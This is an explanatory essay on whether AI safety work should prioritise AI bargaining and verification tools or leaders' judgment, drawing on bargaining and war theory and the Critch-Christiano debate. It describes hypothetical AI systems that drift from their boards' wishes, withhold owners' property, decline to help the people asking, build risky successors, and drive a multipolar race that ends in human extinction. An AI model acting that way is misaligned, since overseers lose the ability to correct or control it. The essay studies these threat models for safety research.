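# Improving Leaders' Judgment or Building AI That Bargains: Which Should AI Safety Put First?

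## Two ways to help rivals reach agreement

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of that harm could come from rivalry, since companies and states racing to build powerful systems may take risks that none would take alone. People in the field have proposed two ways to help such rivals agree. One is to build AI systems that negotiate for their users and check whether the other side keeps its word. The other is to improve leaders' decisions by helping them understand the situation, strengthening the institutions that can overrule them, or giving the public a better-informed say. The two approaches compete for limited researchers and money. Which should come first depends largely on why agreements fail, and a small sale can illustrate the main possible reasons.

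### A sale and how it fails

Suppose a woman will sell her boat for no less than $60,000, and a man will pay at most $80,000 for it. Each limit is a *reservation point*, which Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, a course sheet from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines as the point at which a party's best alternative to a deal becomes preferable to continuing the talks. Every price between the two limits leaves both people better off than no sale, and those prices make up the *bargaining range*. The price within that range determines only how they share the $20,000 gain. At $62,000, for example, the man gains $18,000 and the woman gains $2,000. If her limit were $85,000, the range would be negative in Rowe's terms, and there would be no sale unless one of them changed their limit.

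Even with 20 to share, the two may fail to make a deal. Perhaps she asks for 95 and he offers 45, each hiding their real limit because revealing it would invite a worse offer, and they run out of patience before they find a price they both accept.

Or they settle on 70, but neither trusts the other to deliver. He wants to pay in installments, but she doubts the later ones will arrive. She wants to hand over the boat in spring, but he suspects the new engine will be gone by then. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both parties but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Part of the remedy is *verification*, or checking that a party is keeping its side. Here an inspection on the day of the handover would be enough.

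The sale can also fail at the last step if the owner will not sign after a broker has found a buyer at 75 and arranged the inspection.

Political scientists use the same model to think about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagined two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. In general, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the stake. Both states then prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range has width *a* + *b*, so it exists because fighting is costly. The result assumes that the states are not risk-seeking and that they can divide the stake or compensate each other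 with money or concessions elsewhere.

If such a range almost always exists, why do rational leaders ever miss it? Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, like the hidden prices in the boat sale. The other is a commitment problem, like the missing engine. He set aside two other explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they order wars whose burdens fall on soldiers and citizens, though he thought the second very important in practice. The owner who will not sign belongs with the explanations he set aside.

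### Principals, assistants and tools

A *principal* is the person or body that a negotiator or an AI system acts for, and who can accept or refuse a deal. The boat's owner is her broker's principal. In the cases that matter for AI safety, the principal may be a president, a cabinet or a company's board.

An *intent-aligned AI* is an AI system that tries to do what its principal wants it to do. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* and again in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. An assistant who books a noisy restaurant for an employer who wanted a quiet one has made a mistake, but is still aligned in this sense. Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow, so it covers what the system is trying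 to do but not whether it correctly works out what the right thing is. An intent-aligned AI working for the boat's owner may well point out that she is turning down 15 more than she needs, but it will not sell the boat without her approval.

*Coordination tools* are AI systems that help parties find, negotiate, verify or enforce agreements. A very simple one would let the woman and the man each enter a limit in confidence, and would then report only whether the two overlap. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes more ambitious versions. One is automated negotiation for talks with many parties, little time or information that nobody can share openly. Another is an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak what it sees. (Forethought places these beside "epistemic" and "risk-targeted"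 applications.)

*Judgment* is how accurately decision-makers see their situation, their options and their own interests. Much of the literature calls it epistemics. A boat owner who has paid for a valuation has better judgment about her boat than one who relies on what a neighbor claims his sold for. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that can help, including forecasts on request, automated briefings before a decision, and programs that warn people who are about to do something they may regret. Some of the work on leaders' judgment would therefore consist of building AI, so the choice is not between AI and human effort.

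*Willingness to compromise* is a principal's readiness to authorize a deal that gives up something the principal wants. A couple shows it when they spend one holiday with her parents and the next with his. It differs from judgment because a person can understand an offer perfectly and still not want it. Very deep disagreements about values might remain even in the better-informed world that Forethought describes.

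Two other kinds of work, institutional checks and public deliberation, do not depend on changing a leader's mind. An *institutional check* is a rule or body, such as a court, legislature, board or auditor, that can inspect, delay or overrule a decision-maker. If the sale of the boat requires a co-owner's signature, that requirement is a check. *Public deliberation* is structured discussion in which citizens weigh reasons and produce a collective recommendation, as when a town convenes a panel of residents to advise on a new bridge. The effect of any advice or tool depends on its *uptake*, which is whether decision-makers use it and change what they do as a result, as when a seller reads a valuation and changes the price.

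### Ignorance, misjudgment and considered refusal

A boat owner may walk away from a deal for very different reasons, even if her refusal looks much the same to the man who wanted the boat. Discussions of "unwilling" leaders often don't distinguish between these reasons.

She may not know that a deal exists. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* tells the standard story of two sisters who argue over an orange until they discover that one wants the juice and the other wants the rind for a cake. Such ignorance need not involve any mistake in reasoning. Christopher Blattman, a University of Chicago professor who studies conflict, distinguished uncertainty from misperception in an interview with Thought Economics. Under uncertainty, leaders may act as well as anyone could on poor information and later wish they had known more. Misperception is a bias in which leaders are overconfident,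 or underestimate or demonize the enemy. A buyer who leaves because she reasonably takes the asking price of 95 for the owner's true limit is acting under uncertainty.

Misjudgment occurs when the principal misreads what an offer is worth to her. Suppose the owner turns down 75 because she is sure that another buyer will pay 90, but that buyer does not exist. Her real alternative has not changed, but she bargains as if her limit were 90. Fearon's example shows how such errors can hide the entire bargaining range. If both states feel certain of victory, each values war at 100 − 20 = $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. Yet if the true odds are even, every split between $30 and $70 is still better for both than fighting. *Why Negotiations Fail* (Mnookin, 1993) lists four obstacles to settlement, including cognitive barriers and, separately, reactive devaluation, the habit of thinking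 less of a proposal because the other side made it.

In a considered refusal, the owner understands the offer and has no illusions about other buyers, but she would rather keep the boat because it was her father's. The 60 was the sum she needed, not her reservation point, which is higher than anything the man can pay. Even a skilled broker couldn't find a price that both would accept. The broker might still rescue the sale by changing what is for sale, for instance by giving her the use of the boat every August. Rowe calls this expanding the pie, which means adding things that one side values highly and the other can easily give up.

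Blattman gives Ukraine's resistance to Russia as an example on a larger scale. In UChicago News' *New book examines roots of violence, paths to peace*, he observed that Ukrainians would have accepted a compromise on sovereignty if they had simply weighed costs and benefits. They refused because they found that compromise abhorrent, not because they misunderstood the situation, and they accepted death and destruction to avoid it.

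Some leaders knowingly refuse a deal for reasons their people do not share. If the leader of state A in the $100 example bears none of the $20 that war costs his state, the least he will accept rises from $30 to $50. State B will still let him have up to $70, so the range of acceptable deals narrows but does not disappear. If war also brings him a private benefit, such as a firmer hold on office, his minimum rises by the value of that benefit. Once the benefit is worth more than $20 to him, no deal is possible, even though the citizens who pay for the war would have accepted one. Mnookin's list also covers this problem, under barriers between principals and the agents who act for them, because the leader is the AI system's principal but is supposed to be his citizens' agent.

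Real conflicts combine several of these causes. In the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, Blattman pointed to several behind Russia's invasion of Ukraine: a ruler who pursues national glory and does not have to weigh his citizens' interests, advisers unwilling to bring him bad news, and uncertainty about how well Ukraine would fight and how united the West would be. He also described a commitment problem, since Ukraine was growing stronger and could not easily promise to stop. Saying that "the leader would not compromise" describes the outcome without identifying which of these caused it.

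### The argument for putting judgment first

The case for working on leaders, institutions and the public before coordination tools can be set out in five steps:

1. Good outcomes from advanced AI depend on agreements among rival principals.
2. AI can supply the skill of bargaining.
3. What mostly prevents agreement is principals' refusal, and not a lack of skill.
4. Work on judgment, institutional checks or public deliberation changes that refusal more cheaply than work on coordination tools does.
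5. Therefore that other work deserves priority.

The first four steps together give good reason to accept the fifth, but anyone who rejects one of them needs a different argument for it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, supports premise 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to reach a mostly great future through partial agreement on values combined with trade or compromise than through everyone coming to share the right moral view. "A test case in agreements to slow AI development" covers a more immediate case, a deal among developers to go slowly enough to be confident that their systems are safe.

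Premise 2 affects how much extra work on AI's bargaining skill would achieve. If AI will get better at bargaining as it becomes more capable, extra work on that skill has little *counterfactual effect*, meaning the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the skill needs special work, the case for coordination tools is stronger. Christiano told Filan that making AI systems cooperate effectively or defuse conflicts is a separate line of research from intent alignment. The sections "Will aligned AI solve bargaining by itself?" and "What AI that negotiates and verifies can add" cover the two halves of this question.

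The argument depends heavily on premise 3, which amounts to the claim that refusal is the *binding constraint*, the obstacle that must be eased before easing the others does much good. The binding constraint could instead be lack of skill, or a commitment problem, which can block agreement even between two willing and skillful parties. Raymond Douglas gives a different diagnosis in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025). He argues that basically nobody wants the world to end, so if people bring that about, it will be because they were not good enough at collective action, steering institutions and understanding their situation. "How to tell what is blocking an agreement" sets out ways to distinguish these obstacles, including the arithmetic of easing one while the others remain.

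The reason someone refuses a deal matters for premise 4. A briefing might correct an owner's belief in a buyer who does not exist, but it is less clear how it would change her attachment to her father's boat, or sway a leader who profits from a war while others bear the burden. "Whether better judgment makes leaders more willing to settle" covers the evidence on leaders themselves, and "Institutional checks and AI-assisted public deliberation" covers the evidence on constraining or informing them from outside.

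The conclusion, step 5, is about where the next researcher or million dollars would do more good. It does not require abandoning coordination tools. "How researchers rank the options" and "What funders have chosen to support" describe how people facing that choice have made it, and "What the evidence supports" returns to the conclusion.

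## Will aligned AI solve bargaining by itself?

Several alignment researchers expect AI systems to become good negotiators simply by becoming more capable and more faithful to their principals. Getting one AI system to do what one principal wants is called *single/single alignment*. The harder problem, in which many systems act for many principals, is called *multi/multi delegation*. They claim that once people solve single/single alignment, the aligned systems will solve most of multi/multi delegation for them.

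### The argument from delegation

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The principals who matter, such as governments and company boards, will have AI systems that are intent-aligned and highly capable.
2. A failed bargain that ends in disaster is a disaster for the principals too, so a capable aligned system will foresee it and warn them.
3. The same system can negotiate a way out or, if it negotiates badly, can design a system that does it better.
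4. The principals will ask for this help, listen to it and authorize the deals that come of it.
5. Therefore solving alignment for each principal largely solves coordination among them, and separate research on cooperative AI adds little.

The second half of premise 3 comes from Vanessa Kosoy, a participant in the debate described below. She pointed out that people with an aligned but uncooperative AI could ask it to design a cooperative one. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to rewrite itself as a cooperative one if it gave even a small probability to its peers doing the same. Presumably, a system that can recognize other cooperators loses little by being ready to cooperate with them and gains a lot if it meets one. But recognizing them requires some way to inspect the other system, which is itself a research problem. Kosoy said only that reducing cooperation to alignment in this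 way was plausible and that the question needed more work. In an earlier exchange, she had said that any sufficiently capable AI might automatically be good at coordination, but that this wasn't guaranteed.

Another commenter described how the premise could fail with two nearly aligned systems. Each puts 90% of its weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. Their developers have trained them to play equilibrium strategies, in which neither side can gain by changing course alone, and the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter doubted that very capable systems would behave this way, because a system that plans by predicting what its user would approve of would not choose such a contest, and its bargaining should improve along with its other abilities.

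### Critch's case for the neglected problem

The debate began with Andrew Critch's November 2020 post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch, who has been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, scored fields of research by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, and the same to work on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He argued that companies have strong incentives to fund both. He also scored some multi-agent research low, giving a 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by interacting with one another. He had more hope for computational social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, because he thought societies would need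 it to govern fast-moving AI.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about when companies release products. Critch thought they do so once reliability reaches a fixed level, so better alignment research leads to earlier releases but not safer products. Christiano suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without further research, it might release the system with 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If research raises reliability to 6, the company can release it with a speed of 4, making it slower but safer. Critch replied that in practice reliability outweighs the other qualities so heavily that he could treat it as the only factor.

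He also doubted that giving everyone a faithful assistant would make society healthier, since it could just as well intensify existing quarrels. Christiano answered that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. He did not dispute that coordination matters, and he counted improving institutions directly among the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

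### The automated CEO, decision by decision

Critch's second post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), illustrates the worry with a story. Competing firms sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back from using it lose ground. Soon, mostly automated companies trade with one another faster than banks or regulators can follow. Goods become very cheap. The companies' overwhelmed boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Eventually the machines use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

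Critch retold the story twice, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and it ended the same way both times. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that leads to the same result no matter who carries out each step. In this case, competitive pressure keeps the process going.

Christiano asked how the companies came to ignore their owners. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then pass the proceeds to its shareholders. Critch had described the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters, which sounded to Christiano like plain misalignment. Christiano also asked why an aligned CEO wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered by looking more closely at a single company.

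In his account, the automated CEO at first meets its board regularly, and the board corrects its course. Nothing is wrong at this point.

Then rivals speed up, and the board decides that meetings are slowing the company down and tells the CEO to act without them. If the CEO warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, the board answers, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". An assistant that gives an honest warning and then follows instructions is aligned in Christiano's sense, and nobody has yet tried to bargain. The trouble comes from the board's order, which may itself be sensible if the board can't change how fast its rivals move.

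All the boards would rather slow down together, but they make no deal. Another commenter asked why one of the CEOs, or several reasoning alike, would not bring its board a plan for coordination and start brokering it with the other companies. Critch says only that neither the boards nor their CEOs manage to strike a bargain, which is consistent with several explanations. If a CEO saw the opportunity and kept quiet, it was misaligned. If it missed the opportunity or bungled the talks, it lacked skill, and Christiano agreed with Critch that alignment does not make a system a successful bargainer. If the CEO brought a workable plan and the board rejected it, the board prevented the deal. The boards may also have been willing and their CEOs skillful, but either they could not trust one another or antitrust law, which Critch mentions in passing, barred a deal.

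Left alone, the CEO makes many decisions, each tolerable to the board given the competition, while the company drifts away from what the board wants. Christiano called this a textbook case of misalignment. He argued that a system that takes your property and won't return it when you ask is misaligned, even if daily supervision would have prevented the theft. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If 0.9999 is the chance of getting each decision right, even a very well-aligned system will almost certainly get at least one of a million decisions wrong. Those errors accumulate only if nobody catches them.

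Another comment suggested that the two men were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can correct the CEO in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and the board's order caused most of the harm. If correcting it takes much of the effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned from the start.

At the end of the story, food and oxygen run short. Christiano argued that a company run by an aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories, since its owners need them to live. Critch replied that each board had approved the gradual slippage while wishing that everyone else would stop. That explains how the boards got into danger, but not why a CEO trying to do what its board wants would keep following an old instruction to hurry while the board suffocates. Christiano's argument is stronger here. The extinction requires misaligned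 AI, but the earlier part of the story, in which boards knowingly order more speed than any of them would like, could happen even with aligned AI.

### How hard competition pushes

How free the boards are to refuse depends on how much they would lose by refusing. Critch feared that organizations with no aim beyond acquiring resources would outcompete those that also care about, say, people's relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, your share of the world will have fallen by about half once the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy.

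Critch worried about an earlier stage, in which a faction within one country favors efficiency over human values and makes that country more productive, in steps too small to alarm its leaders. A rival country then feels obliged to copy the first. Christiano kept asking why the faction would win, and why, for example, American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than their governments could. Critch didn't give an example that satisfied him.

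Another participant applied the argument to governments. The United States, its allies and China produced a large share of the world's output, and they had already avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He expected aligned AI advisers to tell their leaders that an unrestrained race was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He thought bargaining was feasible because a deal needed so few governments and each had so much to lose. Critch remained less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology this century in a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction, and about a 3% chance that a single system or group would take over the world.

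When pressed on this, the same participant conceded that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. A leader who knowingly takes such a risk already understands it, and so has already had the benefit of the advice.

Leaders might also overestimate an AI system's military judgment. In one commenter's scenario, governments hand military decisions to AI systems that have done well at other tasks, wrongly assuming they are just as good at this one. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, which lead to a war nobody wanted. The reply was that any AI powerful enough to receive such authority should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders may be unable to tell whether it can unless researchers have already studied how such systems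 behave in conflicts. On that view, cooperation research is worth doing even if aligned AI could in principle do it later, because it helps leaders judge the systems they are delegating to.

### Where the researchers ended up

Christiano wrote a companion piece, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but things still end badly because alignment turns out to be harder. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, thought that each of the two stories needs failures of both alignment and coordination to be plausible. His best guess was that an extra technical researcher would do somewhat more good on intent alignment, other things being equal, but he expected the difference to matter less than which subject the researcher found more interesting.

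Critch agreed warmly with that last point. He said he wanted newcomers to consider the neglected problem and had never wanted Christiano to stop working on alignment. He added that he would change his mind if the big technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Shah later wrote that Critch had persuaded him that settling the ranking was not very important.

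Christiano and Critch, the two main opponents, disagreed less about coordination versus judgment than their quarrel suggests. Christiano ranked better cooperation above some ways of strengthening human abilities, such as giving people bigger brains, but below making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. All three help with future problems but also bring them on sooner, and he thought accurate beliefs offered the best balance. Critch said he fully agreed, with the caveat that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If two rivals each come to believe, with good reason, that the other will defect, their better information may leave them worse off. Christiano also thought that helping existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice, while Critch thought he was underrating the technical work.

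### "People would ask for advice"

The dispute resumed in 2025 over the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its defenders argued that states, companies and other institutions serve people much less reliably than they seem to. If AI systems are aligned to those institutions, people could lose control of their future even if every system obeyed its orders.

One critic replied that people with wise, aligned AI would ask it what a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead to, and choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all power. The critic argued that selfishness would be enough, without any coordination, because shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power. The critic added that problems which take coordination to solve "might not be like this".

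A defender of the paper asked who would be asking the AI for advice. He said chief executives and prime ministers mostly serve the logic of the institutions they appear to run, and get money and status in return. He also imagined an adviser that confirms the danger, says the remedy is massive government reform, and then declines to help further because its overseers work for that government. Such an adviser answers to someone other than the person asking, so it isn't fully aligned with that person.

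Another defender thought that advice would be too slow, because once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organization that waits days for people to think will fall behind. In his model, two teams of humans and AI compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. He predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would lose control.

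The critic answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and leave the humans to decide what to do with the winnings, so B still wins nearly half the time. For the case where alignment is unsolved, he assumed that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If B stops for one month to work on safety, it stays ahead only if it began more than a month in front, which happens a third of the time. If that month's work has an even chance of success, B wins with its humans in charge 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time, a third of its original chance. B's chance falls in this calculation because aligning the AI takes time and may fail, and an adviser that is already aligned would remove both problems.

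The reply is persuasive against the fear that all humans will lose power through inattention alone. It does much less to show that rivals will reach good agreements. The critic thought it quite plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts among humans or with misaligned AI during a rapid AI transition. He considered that a terrible outcome, but not the disempowerment of all humans. On the question of whether aligned AI solves bargaining, it would still count as a failure.

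### Will principals ask, listen and authorize?

In both rounds, the argument from delegation ultimately depends on premise 4. Even if the AI is faithful, sees the danger and can draft a workable treaty, someone still has to want the treaty enough to sign it.

The best case for the premise is that asking takes almost no effort and the principal's own life is at stake. A board doesn't need to be wise or public-spirited to want a forecast of whether it will survive, and an assistant that is trying to help would warn it without being asked. It also helps if only a few parties need to agree. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* mostly expresses worry about a world with several human-controlled superintelligences, but its author concluded after discussion that people could survive in such a world if only a handful of governments controlled the superintelligences. This case is strong where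 ignorance or clumsy negotiation is the only obstacle to agreement.

One objection is that leaders can ignore good advice. The board in Critch's story hears the warning and gives the order anyway. Another participant in the 2025 debate described a similar exchange, in which an aligned system tells its principal that it can build a successor that will win the race but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The participant expected people to accept. If they accept seven such offers in a row, each with its own 10% risk, the chance that every successor is aligned falls below one half, even though the system has been honest and obedient throughout.

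Good advice can even be to keep racing. If a board cannot trust its rivals to slow down, a faithful adviser may have to report that slowing down alone would ruin the company. The board then needs a way to bind everyone to slow down, which a better understanding of its own position won't provide. The adviser might design such a scheme, but the rivals would also have to authorize and trust it.

Advice also cannot remove some principals' reasons for refusing a deal. A leader who profits enough from a war while his citizens bear the losses, for instance, may accept no deal at all. An AI system aligned with him rather than with his citizens could explain the situation perfectly and still have no peace deal to recommend. How often leaders are like him, rather than merely misinformed, is an empirical question, and experiments on whether people act on advice address only part of it.

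Even if aligned AI could solve bargaining, timing would still be a problem. The participant who made the case about governments was skeptical of multi-agent research because aligned systems could do it once they were smart enough. But he also thought that the more important coordination problems arise earlier, between humans, while the systems are still being developed. For example, people would have to agree to build advanced AI slowly before there were AI advisers capable of recommending it.

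## How to tell what is blocking an agreement

Even a leader with a capable and faithful AI adviser may turn down a good deal. Sometimes the best way to end such a refusal is to work on something other than the leader, because removing a common or large obstacle does not always do the most good. Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem, because a country may lack schools, roads, credit and honest courts all at once and its government cannot fix everything.

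### What makes a constraint binding

After 1970, Ghana and Thailand both greatly increased the time their people spent in school. By 2005 Thailand had only reached Ghana's 2000 level, yet its income per person had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. Santos and Hani (2021) report this comparison in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* and argue that skills are a binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the other things that production needs. For example, a country with plenty of graduates and no reliable electricity will not grow much by training more graduates.

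*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) defines the most binding constraint as the obstacle whose slight reduction would increase welfare the most, ignoring any effect on the other obstacles. This need not be the largest obstacle. For example, a country might tax foreign borrowing very heavily but gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax because its firms have few projects worth borrowing for.

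For agreements, λ is how much the chance of a deal rises when someone eases one obstacle slightly. The ordinary sense of "binding" is stricter, since it also requires that easing the other obstacles first does little good. A small model shows how an obstacle can be binding as measured by λ but not in the ordinary sense.

### Three things an agreement needs

Suppose that an agreement needs three things. Someone has to find terms that suit every party, the parties have to be able to verify that everyone keeps to them, and every principal has to authorize them. Call the chances of these *d*, *v* and *w*. If they are independent of one another, the chance of an agreement is

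P = d × v × w

Suppose *d* is 0.6, *v* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.1, which makes P 0.03. These numbers are made up for illustration. Out of 1,000 disputes, someone would find suitable terms in 600, the parties could verify those terms in 300, and all the principals would sign in 30.

Coordination tools mainly raise *d* and *v*. Even if they worked perfectly and raised both to 1, P would be only 0.10, or 100 agreements. Doubling *w* alone, to 0.2, would give 60 agreements and raise the maximum to 200.

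*w* is clearly the binding constraint by Hausmann and colleagues' definition, because one extra percentage point of *w* produces 3 more agreements per 1,000 disputes, compared with 0.6 for *v* and 0.5 for *d*. No factor is binding in the stricter sense, because improving the others still helps. Perfecting both *d* and *v* more than triples the number of agreements, and perfecting verification alone gives 60, as many as doubling *w*. Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, but *w* can double three times before it nears its limit, while *v* can double only once.

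Some theories of bargaining leave out *w*. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AI agents tell each other their demands and split the resource if the demands are compatible. The model has no step in which a principal approves the result. DiGiovanni also assumes, as simplifications to relax later, that the agents have no private information and that all their commitments are credible. The model may still be useful for studying how AI systems make commitments, but it cannot show whether authorization is the bottleneck.

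The stricter sense of "binding" fits a weakest-link model:

P = min(d, v, w)

With the same numbers, P is 0.1. Perfecting *d* and *v* now adds nothing, whereas doubling *w* doubles P. Once *w* passes 0.5, verification becomes the limiting condition and raising *w* further adds nothing. This assumes that the few principals who are willing to sign already have good, verifiable terms, so better tools would help only those who will refuse anyway. It also gives the highest possible P for these numbers, because three conditions can never all hold more often than the rarest of them does. How much coordination tools can add therefore depends partly on whether willing principals lack terms and verification.

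### When verification changes minds

In both models, verification does not affect willingness to agree. This is often unrealistic, since a principal may refuse because she expects the other side to cheat.

Suppose that a third of the 900 refusals in every 1,000 disputes come from distrust of this kind, and that perfect verification would end them. Then *w* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 as *v* rises to 1, and P becomes 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 240 agreements. Of the 210 extra agreements, verification produces 30 directly and 180 by changing principals' minds. Persuasion alone, with *v* still at 0.5, would have to raise *w* to 0.8 to do as well. Verification therefore becomes the priority, even though willingness was the lowest factor at the start and only a third of the refusals came from distrust.

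Hausmann and colleagues discuss such interactions at length but recommend setting them aside in practice and going for the largest direct effect, because reformers can rarely predict how easing one obstacle will change another. In the example, following that advice would mean choosing the wrong project. Easing one obstacle can also make another worse. A government that guards its military secrets may refuse a treaty because it allows inspectors in. If perfect verification lowered *w* from 0.1 to 0.04, P would fall from 0.03 to 0.024.

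### Cost, and what others will do anyway

A funder has to compare what specific projects would achieve with the same money. Suppose that $10 million spent on verification raises *v* from 0.5 to 0.6, while the same sum spent on leaders' judgment raises *w* from 0.10 to 0.11. These figures are also invented, and they again assume that willingness is independent of verification. The first grant produces 6 more agreements per 1,000 disputes and the second produces 3. Verification is the better purchase even though a percentage point of *w* is worth five times as much, because $10 million buys ten points of *v* but only one of *w*.

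Now suppose that governments will pay for the improvement in verification anyway. By the time the funder spends its $10 million on verification, *v* is already 0.6 and the easy work is done, so the money raises *v* only to 0.63 and adds 1.8 agreements. The grant for judgment now adds 3.6, slightly more than before, because every willing principal is more likely to have a deal that the parties can verify. Neglectedness therefore matters in two ways in this model, because other people's spending on one factor lowers the return to spending more on it and raises the return to working on the others.

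The same reasoning applies if AI systems will become good negotiators without special effort. If *d* and *v* would reach 1 anyway, an extra percentage point of *w* would eventually add 10 agreements instead of 3. This favors work on willingness, provided the important agreements can wait until then. The best project also depends on a person's skills. A specialist in tamper-proof sensors may do a great deal for *v* and almost nothing for *w*, so the best project for her may not be the best one for a former diplomat.

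These rankings all depend on estimates that are hard to make. In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman complains that development banks that look for binding constraints seldom end up with priorities, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. For agreements, *w* is the hardest quantity to interpret, because it combines refusals with very different causes.

### A dam on the Nile

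Ethiopia opened the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025. Egypt, which is downstream and depends on the river for most of its water, wants a binding agreement on how Ethiopia will run the dam, especially in long droughts. Egypt's water minister said that Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan had all approved a draft at talks in Washington and that Ethiopia then avoided signing it (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations*, 2026).

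Ethiopia gives a different explanation. It claims a sovereign right to use its own resources and rejects a 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan, as allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) reported. Ethiopia had no part in that treaty, which gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic meters of water a year, gave Sudan 18.5 billion, and made no provision for Ethiopia. Egypt has refused too, deciding to stay away from further talks, as Egypt Independent's *Egypt refuses return to GERD negotiations without binding guarantees* (2026) reported.

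A government would talk about sovereignty whether it sincerely cared about it, was holding out for more money, feared Egypt would use a drought rule to enforce the 1959 shares, or had leaders who profited from defiance. As with the boat owner who walks away, the refusal alone does not reveal its cause. This *identification problem* also affects diagnoses of AI policy. *Breaking the deadlock* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of international AI governance to political economy rather than a lack of foresight, whereas Raymond Douglas blames such failures partly on how poorly people understand their situation.

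Research on war identifies several possible reasons an agreement is blocked. Fearon and Powell (2006) cover private information and commitment problems in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, add leaders who gain personally from conflict. Blattman's list, summarized by Wiblin and Harris (2022) in *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*, also includes misperceptions and "intangible incentives" such as revenge. Here, misperceptions count as false beliefs and intangible incentives as values.

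### One refusal, five causes

In a hypothetical case simpler than the Nile, Highland has a dam upstream of Delta's farms. In a dry year, Highland could release extra water, which would lose it $40 million in electricity but save Delta $60 million in crops. Delta offers $50 million for the water, so each country would gain $10 million. Highland's president refuses and declares that no foreigner will tell his country how to run its river.

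The first thing to check is whether the offer is good. If Delta had offered $35 million, Highland's refusal would need no further explanation. An upstream state may also want very little that its neighbor can provide. Boyes and Lynch-Dombroski (2025) argue in *River Conflicts and Hydrological Dominance* that a state's relative dominance over a river can be crucial to its willingness to cooperate. But Highland would gain from a $50 million offer, and its president still refuses.

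**Private information.** Highland may not know what the water is worth to Delta, and thinks $60 million and $100 million equally likely. If it holds out for $95 million, it has an even chance of getting it, for an average gain of 0.5 × (95 − 40) = $27.5 million. Accepting the offer would gain it a guaranteed $10 million. Holding out is a sensible gamble, but the true value is $60 million, so the gamble fails and the crops die. A survey of Delta's farms by someone Highland trusts would end the refusal. Delta's word alone would not be enough, because Highland knows Delta would claim $60 million in either case.

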